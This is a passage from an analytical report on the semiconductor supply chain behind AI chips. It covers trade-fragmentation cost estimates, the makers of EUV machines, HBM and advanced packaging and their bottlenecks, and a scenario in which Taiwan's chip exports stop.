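That acceleration warrants caution because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It describes the cost of holding foreign assets as rising nearly fourfold under extreme fragmentation, but its own formula and estimates give a rise of about 3%. The paper also places advanced packaging almost entirely in the Netherlands, although the leading supplier is in Taiwan. Losses could plausibly speed up as credit tightens, but the fivefold figure is hard to rely on until someone reconciles the formula with the results. The model also doesn't include chip shortages,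 so a country in it can always get more AI capital by paying more.

### What the IMF expects

RTTNews' *Geoeconomic Fragmentation To Cut Off Upto 7% Of Global GDP* reports an early 2023 estimate by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff that trade fragmentation could cost between 0.2% and 7% of world output. The loss could reach 8–12% in some countries if technology decoupled as well. The 8–12% range matches that of Góes and Bekkers and may well come from their work, so it should not count as independent confirmation. These estimates are for a hypothetical breakup, unlike the IMF's growth forecasts, which are based on policies in force.

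The cost of managed trade has been much lower. In October 2025, the IMF (2025) estimated a cumulative loss of about 0.2% of world output by the end of 2026, relative to its forecast a year earlier. This figure also reflects other changes between the two forecasts, some of which offset the tariffs. By April 2026, tariffs had fallen. The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026) assumed an average US tariff of 13.5%, down from 18.7% in the October forecast.

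The war in the Middle East was then a harder test of the forecasts. In April, the IMF (2026) expected world growth of 3.1% in 2026 if the conflict was short and oil averaged $82 a barrel, and 2.5% in an adverse scenario with oil at about $100. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that oil will average $95.74 for the year, much closer to the adverse scenario, but still forecasts growth of 3.1%.

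Part of the explanation is lucky timing, since the AI investment boom was supporting demand, and the rest is adaptation. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), a Chinese business news report, summarizes the IMF's account that shippers found other routes, companies ran down stocks, and producers elsewhere raised output. The IMF also warned that these adjustments are limited and that stocks are already lower. In its analysis, price rises do more damage, and for longer, when supplies have physically stopped than when traders are only nervous about geopolitics.

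### The bill for making every chip at home

None of these models has a separate chip industry. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known estimate that does. It covers the national self-sufficiency scenario for chips, estimating what it would have cost in 2019 for each major region to supply all its own chips, including the design software, materials and manufacturing equipment.

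The estimated cost was $900 billion to $1,225 billion upfront, plus $45–125 billion a year in running costs. Factories account for most of the upfront sum. The low end assumes one local company for each activity in each region, and the high end assumes three. The United States would have had to invest $350–420 billion and China $175–250 billion.

If companies passed on all the extra costs, chip prices would rise by 35–65%. Based on 2019 world chip sales of $412 billion, that would bring in about $144–268 billion more a year. After the extra running costs, roughly $100–143 billion a year would be left to pay for the new factories and research, which would recover the upfront investment in about nine years.

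The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, worked on the study in partnership with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and two of the four authors were on SIA's staff, according to SIA's *Study Identifies Benefits and Vulnerabilities of Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). The industry presumably paid for at least some of the work. In a submission sent with the study, SIA (2021) called copying the whole supply chain in one country "unrealistically expensive". The study instead recommended $20–50 billion in federal incentives for American plants, along with open trade and narrow export controls, all of which suited SIA's members.

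An interest in the result does not make the arithmetic wrong, and several assumptions make self-sufficiency look too cheap. Varas and colleagues assume that companies would keep their existing cost structure while selling to much smaller markets. They leave out failed projects, although each region would have to develop its own version of machines that took ASML and its partners decades to develop. They also assume that local suppliers of tools and designs would need 5 to 15 years of research before they could sell anything. For most of that time, a country without foreign suppliers could not buy enough advanced chips at any price, and the 35–65% figure does not include the effects of that shortage.

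The figures are also old. BCG was still citing the saving of roughly $1 trillion in May 2024, but by then AI had changed the market. World chip sales reached about $630 billion that year. If the upfront cost had grown in line with sales, it would have been $1.4–1.9 trillion. This scaling is crude, because part of the growth in sales came from higher prices for AI chips and did not require more factories. Leading-edge plants have also become much more expensive. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 at $12 billion, and by April 2024 it expected to spend more than $65 billion on three, with newer processes than it had first planned. A current estimate would also have to include far more HBM and advanced packaging, which were small businesses in 2019.

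### The same shortage at two elasticities

A factory that loses an input can at first use only what is in its warehouse. Over a longer period, such as in a trade model run to 2040, buyers have time to find new suppliers and redesign their products. Economists can represent both cases with the same equation, called a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, by changing the number that sets how easily one input can replace another.

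Suppose an input makes up 5% of a factory's costs, and set both its normal supply and the factory's normal output to 1. If the supply falls to x and all other inputs stay the same, then:

output = [0.05 × x^((σ − 1) ÷ σ) + 0.95]^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace the missing one. It differs from the trade elasticity, which concerns substitution between versions of the same good from different countries.

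If the factory loses half of the input, x is 0.5. With σ at 2, which might be reasonable after several years, output falls by 2.9%. With σ at 0.1, which might be reasonable in the first weeks, it falls by 30.5%. If no substitution is possible, output falls by half. The input's share of costs is 5% in every case, so an input's low cost is a very poor guide to the damage from losing it.

The value of one more unit of the input also rises, by about 39% in the flexible case and about 27-fold in the rigid one. A 27-fold price rise would send every buyer looking for an alternative, and that search tends to raise the elasticity of substitution, σ. A long-run elasticity therefore understates the immediate damage, and a short-run one overstates how long the damage will last.

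Counts of irreplaceable inputs are biased in the opposite direction from the trade models. Varas and colleagues found more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region held over 65% of the market. One example is C4F6, a gas for etching memory chips, with annual sales of only about $250 million. They calculated that losing one of the three largest supplying countries would remove $60–100 million of the gas and cost makers of flash memory $10–18 billion in revenue. They similarly compared $400 million of imports of the Japanese chemicals at issue in 2019 with the $80 billion of South Korean chip exports that those imports supported.

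Such ratios correctly describe what happens if nobody reacts. The South Korean case is weak evidence of how well companies adapt, because Japan kept approving many shipments.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany provides a better test, because economists published their predictions before the gas stopped. In early 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germans debated whether to end energy imports from Russia, which had supplied about 55% of their gas. Nine economists, including Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and Moritz Schularick, estimated in *What if?*, published that March, that an immediate stop would cost between 0.5% and 3% of German GDP. They assumed that gas was hard but not impossible to replace in the short run.

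Others expected much larger losses. Tom Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, traced the shortage through industrial supply chains and warned that the loss could reach 12% in the first year. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models for such a decision.

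Germany did not impose an embargo, but Russia cut deliveries from June and shut its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. The German economy still grew by 1% to 2% in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023. Gas consumption fell by roughly a fifth during the first winter. Importers bought more gas from Norway and more delivered by tanker, power companies burned coal, and households turned down their heating. Chemical companies closed some of their ammonia plants and bought ammonia from countries where gas was cheaper. Output fell steeply in the industries that use the most energy, but the collapse that Krebs and Brudermüller feared did not spread to the rest of manufacturing.

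The outcome was much closer to the prediction in *What if?*, but it doesn't fully settle the argument. The cut-off came about five months later than the economists had modeled, which gave Germany time to fill its gas stores. The winter was also mild, and the government spent heavily to limit the damage. The economy grew in 2022, but by less than the nearly 4% that forecasters had expected before the war. Higher interest rates and weak exports explain some of that shortfall, and nobody can say exactly how much was due to gas.

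How far the German experience applies to AI hardware depends on which of those adjustments are available. Many countries sell gas, and many sell some of the chemicals and metals that chip plants use, so buyers who lose one supplier can bid for another's output. The German companies also bought finished ammonia abroad, and the AI equivalent is renting computing time in another country. Renting helps a Chinese company shut out by export controls, but it would help much less if Taiwan's chip supply stopped, because data centers everywhere would be short of new chips. A chipmaker that loses access to ASML has no other seller of EUV machines to turn to.

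## The steps in making an AI chip and who controls them

EUV machines are the extreme case, but several other inputs to an AI chip also come from one company or one country. The damage from losing one depends on how long a replacement would take and how long existing stocks last. Losing design software would hardly affect output in the first year, but building a substitute could take a decade. If the main packaging plants closed, customers would run out of finished chips in about a month, although other companies could eventually take over some of the work.

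### Design software, wafers and chemicals

Chip designers write code that describes what a chip should do. Design software then places billions of transistors and the wires between them, and checks that signals arrive on time and that the factory can print the layout. American companies design most of the AI chips used outside China and also dominate the market for design software. SEMI (2025), a trade association for suppliers to chipmakers, puts Synopsys's share of that market at about 31%, Cadence's at 30% and Siemens EDA's at 13%. Siemens EDA has a German owner but is based in Oregon.

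A new supplier of chip-design software would need detailed data from a leading-edge factory, because the software has to predict how that factory's transistors will behave. A reasonable guess is that a full replacement would take five to ten years. A ban on selling the software has little effect on chips already in production, because the factory has their masks. It affects the next design and usually the corrections to that design, because only 14% of new designs work the first time, according to SEMI. The United States banned sales to China in May 2025 but lifted the ban about six weeks later, too soon for it to do visible harm.

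Manufacturers make silicon wafers by pulling a single large crystal from molten silicon and slicing it. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the world's supply. GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea make most of the rest, so a chipmaker that lost one supplier could switch to another after testing the new wafers for some months. If all the Japanese supply disappeared, the other companies would need two or three years to build enough new plants.

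Japan has a stronger hold on photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm supply nearly all the resist for EUV. Chipmakers adjust hundreds of process settings to suit one resist, so switching can take a year or more even when another product exists. Resist also spoils after some months, which limits how much a factory can store. Two other Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make the blank plates for EUV masks.

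A shortage of resist would reduce chip shipments sooner than a shortage of wafers. Suppose a factory holds six weeks' stock of each, takes 13 weeks to process a wafer, and needs another ten weeks before the finished chips ship. If deliveries of silicon wafers stop, the factory can still finish every wafer it has started, and shipments continue for 29 weeks. But a wafer needs fresh resist for each new layer. If deliveries of resist stop, the factory runs out after six weeks and cannot finish the wafers it is processing, so shipments end after about 16 weeks.

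### How an EUV machine works

The light from an EUV machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the best DUV machines. To make EUV light, the machine drops tiny beads of molten tin through a vacuum and fires a laser at each one twice. The first pulse flattens the bead, and the second turns it into a light-emitting plasma about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the latest machines do this 60,000 times a second.

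Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 precisely made layers but reflects only about 70% of the light. Ten in a row would pass on 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. That loss is one reason the light source was so hard to develop. The source in ASML's 2010 prototype produced one watt, but volume production needed about 250.

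ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands from parts made in several countries. Carl Zeiss SMT, in Germany, is the only supplier of optics for ASML's lithography machines, according to a longform.social essay on ASML's annual report. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser that hits the tin. The light source comes from San Diego, home of its developer, Cymer, which ASML bought in 2013. The US government claims authority over exports of the Dutch machine partly because of these American parts. ASML has 5,100 suppliers in all, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report for 2025.

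ASML shipped its first EUV machine for high-volume production in 2018, eight years after the prototype, and research had begun long before that. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once led lithography, never brought a production EUV machine to market. A country starting without Zeiss or Cymer would therefore probably need more than ten years to build one. Copying a proven design could shorten that, since ASML had to discover which approaches worked, but the country would still have to find or train suppliers for thousands of parts.

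The machines are scarce even with open trade. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines and planned to increase it by 30% in 2027, to about 85. It was considering another 30% increase for 2028, to around 110. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed its planned capacity in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

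### Why installed machines still need ASML

A chipmaker that could not buy new EUV machines would keep the ones it had, so its output would at first stop growing rather than fall. Losing parts and service would be worse. Tin gradually coats the mirror that collects the light, the devices that release the tin droplets wear out, and ASML's engineers work at customers' plants to keep the machines within tolerance. ASML also reuses about 90% of the parts returned by customers and its own factories, so a plant cut off from ASML would lose repairs as well as new parts.

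Service and upgrades brought ASML €2.76 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 30% of its sales. That figure overstates the cost of keeping EUV machines running, because it also covers DUV machines and improvements that customers could do without for a while. Still, upgrades can give a chipmaker a lot more capacity without the wait for a new factory. ASML's current main EUV model can expose 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the model before it.

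The failure of even one EUV machine can cut a plant's output substantially. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and a machine makes 230 exposures an hour for 70% of the year, it can handle about 5,900 wafers a month. A plant that makes 35,000 wafers a month would need six machines and would lose about a sixth of its output if one failed. Real plants need more machines than this because the rated speed assumes a low dose of light. The plant could use parts from the broken machine to repair the other five, which would slow the decline but leave it with fewer machines.

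No leading-edge factory has had to run EUV machines without ASML's help, so nobody outside the industry can say with confidence how fast output would fall without it. The first losses would probably come within months, as parts that wear out quickly ran short. Plants with large stocks of spare parts, or skilled engineers of their own, might keep most machines running for a year or two.

### The other tools

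A leading-edge factory also needs machines to deposit thin films, etch them, clean wafers and find defects. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are strong in these tools. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes nearly all the machines used with EUV lithography to coat wafers with resist and develop it. Another Japanese company, Lasertec, is the only seller of machines that inspect EUV masks with EUV light. Only ASML and Nikon sell machines for the finest DUV lithography, which uses a film of water under the lens.

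Many of these companies have a rival, so a buyer that lost one supplier could often replace it in one to three years, with most of that time spent waiting for delivery and adjusting the process. Losing both the American and the Japanese suppliers would leave a buyer far worse off.

Toolmakers already cannot keep up with orders. At a ceremony for a new TSMC plant in Arizona, the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked that he had invited the equipment suppliers because "they did not give us enough tools". He pointed out the heads of ASML, Applied Materials and Lam and told customers to press them, rather than TSMC, for wafers. TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) adds that industry reports had described the same problem for months. Buyers cut off from one of these suppliers would therefore wait a long time for another's machines.

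### Making the processor

Epoch AI assumes in its estimate that TSMC has 85% to 95% of world capacity at 5 nm and below. Samsung and Intel have nearly all the rest. According to SEMI, an advanced plant costs $20–30 billion and takes years to build. It also uses up to 15 million liters of very pure water a day and up to 100 megawatts of power, about what 73,000 H100s draw at the rate given earlier.

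New plants will not end the dependence on Taiwan soon. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide. Over the next few years it plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call.

Spare capacity at Samsung or Intel would not help a chip designer immediately. Each company's process has its own transistors and layout rules, so engineers would have to redo much of the physical design, order new masks and test the result. That usually takes one to two years. If TSMC's factories stopped, chips they had already finished would keep reaching customers for around ten weeks if packaging plants were still working, but most of those plants would also close in a stoppage across Taiwan.

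### Memory, packaging and servers

A stack of HBM has eight or twelve chips of DRAM, the ordinary kind of computer memory, on top of a base chip. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by the research company SemiAnalysis. They expect the ratio to approach four with the next generation, HBM4. Making more HBM therefore leaves much less memory for phones and PCs.

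Two of the three main HBM makers are South Korean, and the American one, Micron, produces most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. HBM also depends on ASML, because memory makers are replacing repeated DUV exposures with single EUV ones, as its chief executive explained in Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. A company that already makes advanced DRAM needs several years to learn to make HBM well, and one without DRAM plants would probably need a decade.

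If HBM deliveries were cut off, packaging would halt within weeks. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory relates to AI chips and that about half of the raw materials for those chips are HBM, which implies a stock of about $1.4 billion of HBM. Nvidia used about $24 billion of HBM in 2025, or nearly $470 million a week, so this stock would last about three weeks, and less at the faster pace of late 2025. Chips already in the packaging line would keep coming out for around eight weeks after that.

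TSMC leads in advanced packaging, but it has more competition there than in fabrication. Amkor, an American company, and ASE of Taiwan can do similar work, and Nvidia used Amkor to package H200s meant for China. Intel has its own packaging method, which Google and Amazon have begun to adopt for some chips. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, July 2026) describes how shortages were pushing orders to companies like these.

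Recent growth suggests that packaging would also be faster to rebuild. TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimated 130,000 by the end of 2026, at least an eightfold rise in three years, and reported plans for 260,000 by 2028. No advanced logic process has grown nearly as fast from such a large base. But TSMC did this with its own engineers and suppliers, and a newcomer would probably take two to four years. It would also need an insulating film for the chip's base board that comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company.

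If packaging plants closed suddenly, the stock of finished chips would not last long. Nvidia's was worth $8.8 billion at cost in January 2026. If three quarters of that was AI chips, about $4.2 billion remains after excluding about $2.4 billion of H200s stranded by export controls. Nvidia was using $13.4 billion of components a quarter, so the remaining stock equaled about four weeks of production.

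Server assembly is the easiest step to move. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do most of it, but they have plants in several countries, and American, Chinese and European companies also build servers. A new assembly line takes months to set up. Parts are the weak point, because one missing connector can delay a server full of expensive chips. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (December 2026) reported that Broadcom was short of optical parts and circuit boards as well as wafers and packaging.

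### How much of each part AI was using in 2025

When trade shrinks, AI companies can keep their supply of a part by taking it from other buyers, if those buyers have enough to give up. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers.

To estimate the world's supply of wafers, the researchers divided TSMC's reported revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC's 3 nm revenue was $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which is about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Dividing by TSMC's assumed 90% share gives 445,000 worldwide. For CoWoS, they used industry reports of monthly capacity. For HBM, they used the makers' revenue and market shares, which implied a market of about $35 billion for the year.

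They then estimated demand from the number of chips each designer had sold, the memory and silicon area each type of chip requires, and an allowance for parts that fail. Because a chip sells weeks after its parts are made, they shifted demand back in time to line it up with the supply that met it. They also added chips that sat in warehouses or that export controls had kept from sale. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values for prices, yields and delays.

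A later version of the study counts wafers when the factory finishes them and tracks each quarter separately. It gives slightly lower shares for 2025, at about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000 TSMC wafers at 3 nm in the last quarter of 2025 is also fairly close to Epoch AI's 400,000. The study's shares leave out other designers, including Huawei, Meta and Microsoft, so AI's true share of each part was somewhat higher.

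The quarterly figures show that the scarcest part can change within months. The four companies used 99% of CoWoS capacity in early 2025, but only 84% at the end of the year, after TSMC had expanded it. Their share of HBM rose to 97% over the same period, as new Nvidia chips carried much more memory and American export controls took effect against Chinese buyers, who had been stockpiling. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to China. Once those sales stopped, China was short of memory and American designers took much of the supply.

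The other 88% of advanced logic wafers in 2025 went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, and Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. But AI companies could afford to pay more for them. Logic wafers made up $7.0 billion of the $52.1 billion that the four designers spent on components, so doubling logic wafer prices would have raised their component costs by only 13%.

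With a 12% share of wafers, AI companies could also have doubled their supply by taking only about one in seven of the wafers that went to other buyers. They could not have done the same for HBM, because it has few other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that some customers even offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

### The bottleneck in late 2026

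That reserve of logic wafers shrank quickly in 2026. The main AI chips, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, began moving to TSMC's 3 nm process at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12% because they cover only the 3 nm process, not the whole 3–5 nm range, and include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers. Part of the apparent jump therefore comes from these differences, but TSMC's revenue also points to a large shift. High-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

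Some of the wafers used for phone chips could still be used for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 3 nm wafers to AI would be enough to make 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7 chips, equivalent to about 3.5 million H100s. But each of those chips would also need HBM, and memory makers now have less reason to switch to making it because the price of ordinary memory has risen so much.

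Other observers disagree about which part is scarcest. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argued in mid-2026 that HBM had become the tightest limit, citing a forecast that the CoWoS shortfall would narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that all three were still in short supply.

Price forecasts support the view that logic wafers had become a serious limit. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported in June that TSMC still could not meet demand after raising its 3 nm capacity to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month, and that prices were expected to rise 15%. In October, TSMC told investors that supply would be even tighter in 2027 and that tools remained scarce (박, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, 2026). The company was trying to calm fears about a slowdown in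 AI spending, so it had a reason to stress demand. But it was also adding another expensive 3 nm plant in Taiwan, which suggests it expected the shortage to last.

On balance, HBM and 3 nm wafers both limited AI chip production in late 2026, and packaging was close to doing so. Wafer supply depended on how fast toolmakers could deliver equipment. Some slack remained because Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were still outselling Rubin in 2026, use the older 5 nm family of processes.

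A trade shock would now hurt AI more than it would have in 2025. Suppose half of all 3 nm wafers disappeared and AI companies outbid everyone else for the rest. They would lose a sixth of their supply if AI normally used 60% of output, and 42% if it used 86%.

### What each economy would lack on its own

Europe could build most of an EUV machine but hardly any AI chips. It has ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf, as well as companies that make deposition and packaging tools, and Siltronic supplies silicon wafers. It would need to reproduce the light source now made in San Diego, which might take only a few years because ASML owns the design. The lack of advanced chip factories is a bigger problem. Intel's plant in Ireland is Europe's only large one with EUV, and TSMC's plant in Dresden will make chips at 12 nm and above. Europe has had no large DRAM maker since the German company Qimonda went bankrupt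 in 2009, so it would have no HBM. Even with its own machines, Europe would probably need at least ten years to make a competitive AI chip in quantity.

Japan has the opposite strengths. It makes wafers, resists, mask blanks, packaging materials and many of the tools, and Nikon can supply DUV lithography. Micron makes advanced DRAM in Hiroshima, which gives Japan a start on HBM. Japan is weak in advanced logic, where Rapidus, a company with heavy government support, is trying to begin production at 2 nm. It also has no maker of EUV machines and little design software of its own. Japan could run its few installed EUV machines until parts ran out, then fall back on Nikon's DUV machines, which would let it make older AI chips at higher cost and in modest numbers.

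South Korea comes closest to making a complete AI chip on its own. Samsung makes advanced logic chips and HBM, and also does packaging. The South Korean start-up Rebellions sells an AI chip with a Samsung processor, Samsung memory and Samsung packaging. But the country's factories rely on Dutch, American and Japanese tools, Japanese resist and American design software. SK Hynix also gets the base chips for its HBM4 from TSMC, though Samsung makes its own. If trade stopped, South Korea could produce useful AI chips for perhaps a year or two, with output falling as machines failed. Like any other country, it would then need a decade or more to replace EUV.

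The table shows what each economy would lack under national self-sufficiency. It counts factories by location, regardless of who owns them. The entries are judgments about production in late 2026. "Volume" means an economy can do the step, but not at the scale AI now uses.

| Step | United States | China | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Little | Leading-edge tools | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all | Most |
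| Silicon wafers | Volume | Volume at the highest quality | Little | Some volume | Little | Some volume |
| EUV resist and mask blanks | Most | Nearly all | Nearly all | Most | Little | Most |
| EUV machines | Optics, drive laser, final assembly | Machines proven in volume production | Whole machine | Whole machine | Whole machine | Light source |
| Other tools | Fine DUV lithography, resist coaters | The most advanced types | Nearly all | Most, including lithography | Some etching and inspection | Most etching and inspection |
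| Leading-edge logic | Volume | Volume, and EUV processes | Little | Volume | Nearly all | All but one large plant |
| HBM | Nearly all | Latest generations, volume | Volume | Some base chips | Volume | All |
| Advanced packaging | Volume | Volume at the highest density | Some materials | Volume | Volume | Nearly all |
| Server assembly | Volume, many parts | Little | Some parts | Volume | Volume | Volume, many parts |

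## What the United States and its allies could make without Taiwan

If Taiwan's exports stopped, the United States, South Korea, Japan and Europe could still trade with one another and supply most of what each lacked. But they would be short of leading-edge chip factories and even shorter of advanced packaging plants. New plants take years to build, so for the first few years the allies would depend mostly on those they already had.

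### How the supply would run out

Suppose that all exports from Taiwan stop on January 1, 2027, that factories elsewhere suffer no damage and that the allies keep trading freely. AI chips usually travel by air, so those in transit would arrive within days. Nvidia's stock of finished chips equaled about four weeks of production in early 2026, although some of it was presumably in Taiwan. Server makers in Mexico, the United States and elsewhere would have perhaps another month's worth of uninstalled chips. Deliveries to data centers would stay close to normal in January and then fall to almost nothing by the end of March. Some server makers would have to stop sooner for lack of Taiwanese circuit boards or connectors.

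Far more chips would be stuck inside Taiwan's factories. If a wafer takes 13 weeks to process, and packaging, testing and shipping take ten more, then 23 weeks of future supply, or 44% of a year's chips, is in production at any moment. This is broadly consistent with TSMC's accounts, which showed 82 days of inventory in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张.

The effect of a blockade on those chips depends on Taiwan's electricity supply. If the power stations keep running, TSMC can finish the wafers and store them, so a three-month blockade mostly delays the chips. If the gas runs out, the chip plants shut down. Most of the unfinished wafers would be ruined, because many processing steps have to follow each other within hours. Engineers would then need months to restart and recalibrate the machines, so the world could lose more than six months of production from a three-month blockade.

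TSMC's plant in Arizona would still make wafers, but *TSMC Risk*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, points out that the plant's chips go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. From the first week, finished wafers would pile up in Phoenix and HBM would pile up in South Korea, because few plants could package them together.

The quickest replacement might be Nvidia's H200, an older chip that Amkor has already packaged. Its processor uses the same family of processes as the Arizona plant, so Nvidia could have the wafers made there and packaged in South Korea. Nvidia would need a new source for the silicon base under the chips, but factories with much older equipment can make that part. Preparation would take a few weeks, the wafers 13 weeks and packaging about eight, so the first chips would arrive in the summer. Another packaging company would take longer to master the newer Blackwell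 chips because their base is more complicated, with small silicon bridges inside it.

| Time since the stoppage | New AI chips reaching data centers, compared with before | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 80–100% | Chips in transit, in warehouses and at server makers |
| Months 2–3 | Falling from about 60% to under 10% | The last of those stocks |
| Months 4–6 | 0–5% | Trial batches from packaging plants outside Taiwan |
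| Months 7–12 | Rising from about 5% to 12% | Arizona wafers and some from Samsung |

These percentages are rough judgments, and the figures for the second half of the year depend mainly on packaging.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona plant has been producing 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. Its yields, the share of chips that work, now match those in Taiwan, according to a City of Phoenix statement quoted in TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026). TSMC doesn't publish the plant's capacity, but about 25,000 wafers a month is a reasonable guess for the end of 2026. In 2020, the company planned for 20,000 wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) reports that 4 nm capacity there was growing 1.8-fold in 2026.

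Arizona has about 6% of TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and below. The company could make 160,000–175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in mid-2026. Its 5 nm family brought in 28% of wafer revenue in the third quarter and 3 nm brought in 33%, but 5 nm wafers are cheaper, so the two volumes were probably about equal. Tom's Hardware estimates that 2 nm capacity would reach about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Together, the three come to roughly 425,000 wafers a month.

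The second plant will make 3 nm chips. TSMC was installing equipment there in October and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. The third plant, for 2 nm chips, is due to receive its first equipment in September 2027, and workers are preparing the site for a fourth, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. If the third plant takes as long as the second to go from receiving equipment to volume production, it could start volume production in mid-2028, though a newer process may well take longer.

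In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its planned US investment, bringing the total to $265 billion. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the increase to the January trade deal with Taiwan and counts 12 planned factories and packaging plants. TSMC's website lists six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research center under its existing plans, with "several more" factories to follow. When TSMC reported its results in July, its chief executive, Wei, said the addition would be four or more plants, including packaging plants.

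In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts that there was a plan but that its timing would depend on the market and on customers. TSMC expected to invest $60–64 billion worldwide in 2026. At that rate, the $265 billion commitment would take more than four years even if TSMC spent nothing anywhere else, and it is also building 13 plants in Taiwan. The commitment is therefore best read as a plan for the 2030s as much as for this decade.

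Wei has also said that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona "after completion." He said this when TSMC planned six factories there, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reported, and the last two depend on future demand. The share today is zero, because TSMC makes 2 nm chips only in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan.

The same report gives a goal of at least 100,000 wafers a month for the Arizona site. If all of those were at 2 nm or beyond, they would be 30% of a total TSMC capacity of about 333,000 at those nodes. TSMC plans to increase its 2 nm capacity by 70% a year through 2028, which would take it from 90,000 wafers a month to about 260,000. Its total would then pass 333,000 in 2029, so Arizona could hardly reach the 30% share before then, even if every plant opened on time.

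Packaging is further behind. All 11 advanced packaging plants that Tom's Hardware lists for TSMC are in Taiwan. In July 2026 the company was still doing preparatory work for its first in Arizona, which probably won't produce much before 2029. Amkor is building a plant nearby that it hopes to open in 2028. Until one of these plants opens, AI chips made at TSMC's Arizona site have to be packaged abroad or by Intel.

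### Intel, Samsung and Rapidus

Intel has the only other leading-edge factories in the United States. Its newest process, 18A, competes with TSMC's 2 nm generation and went into mass production in Arizona in the autumn of 2025. Tom's Hardware puts that plant's full capacity at around 40,000 wafers a month.

Intel has little experience making other companies' processors. Its manufacturing division had revenue of $17.8 billion in 2025, but only $307 million came from outside customers, mostly for packaging. Intel also needs its factories for its own chips. It reportedly plans to bring 80–90% of the main processor dies for its next generation of PC chips back from TSMC. If supply from Taiwan stopped, server makers would also want more Intel processors, because AMD's are made in Taiwan and every AI server needs some ordinary processors.

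Press reports that TrendForce collected put Intel's 18A yields as high as 85% in mid-2026, up from 65%. That is good for PC chips, but a large AI processor has far more area in which a defect can fall. In the simplest model, the share of perfect chips is:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

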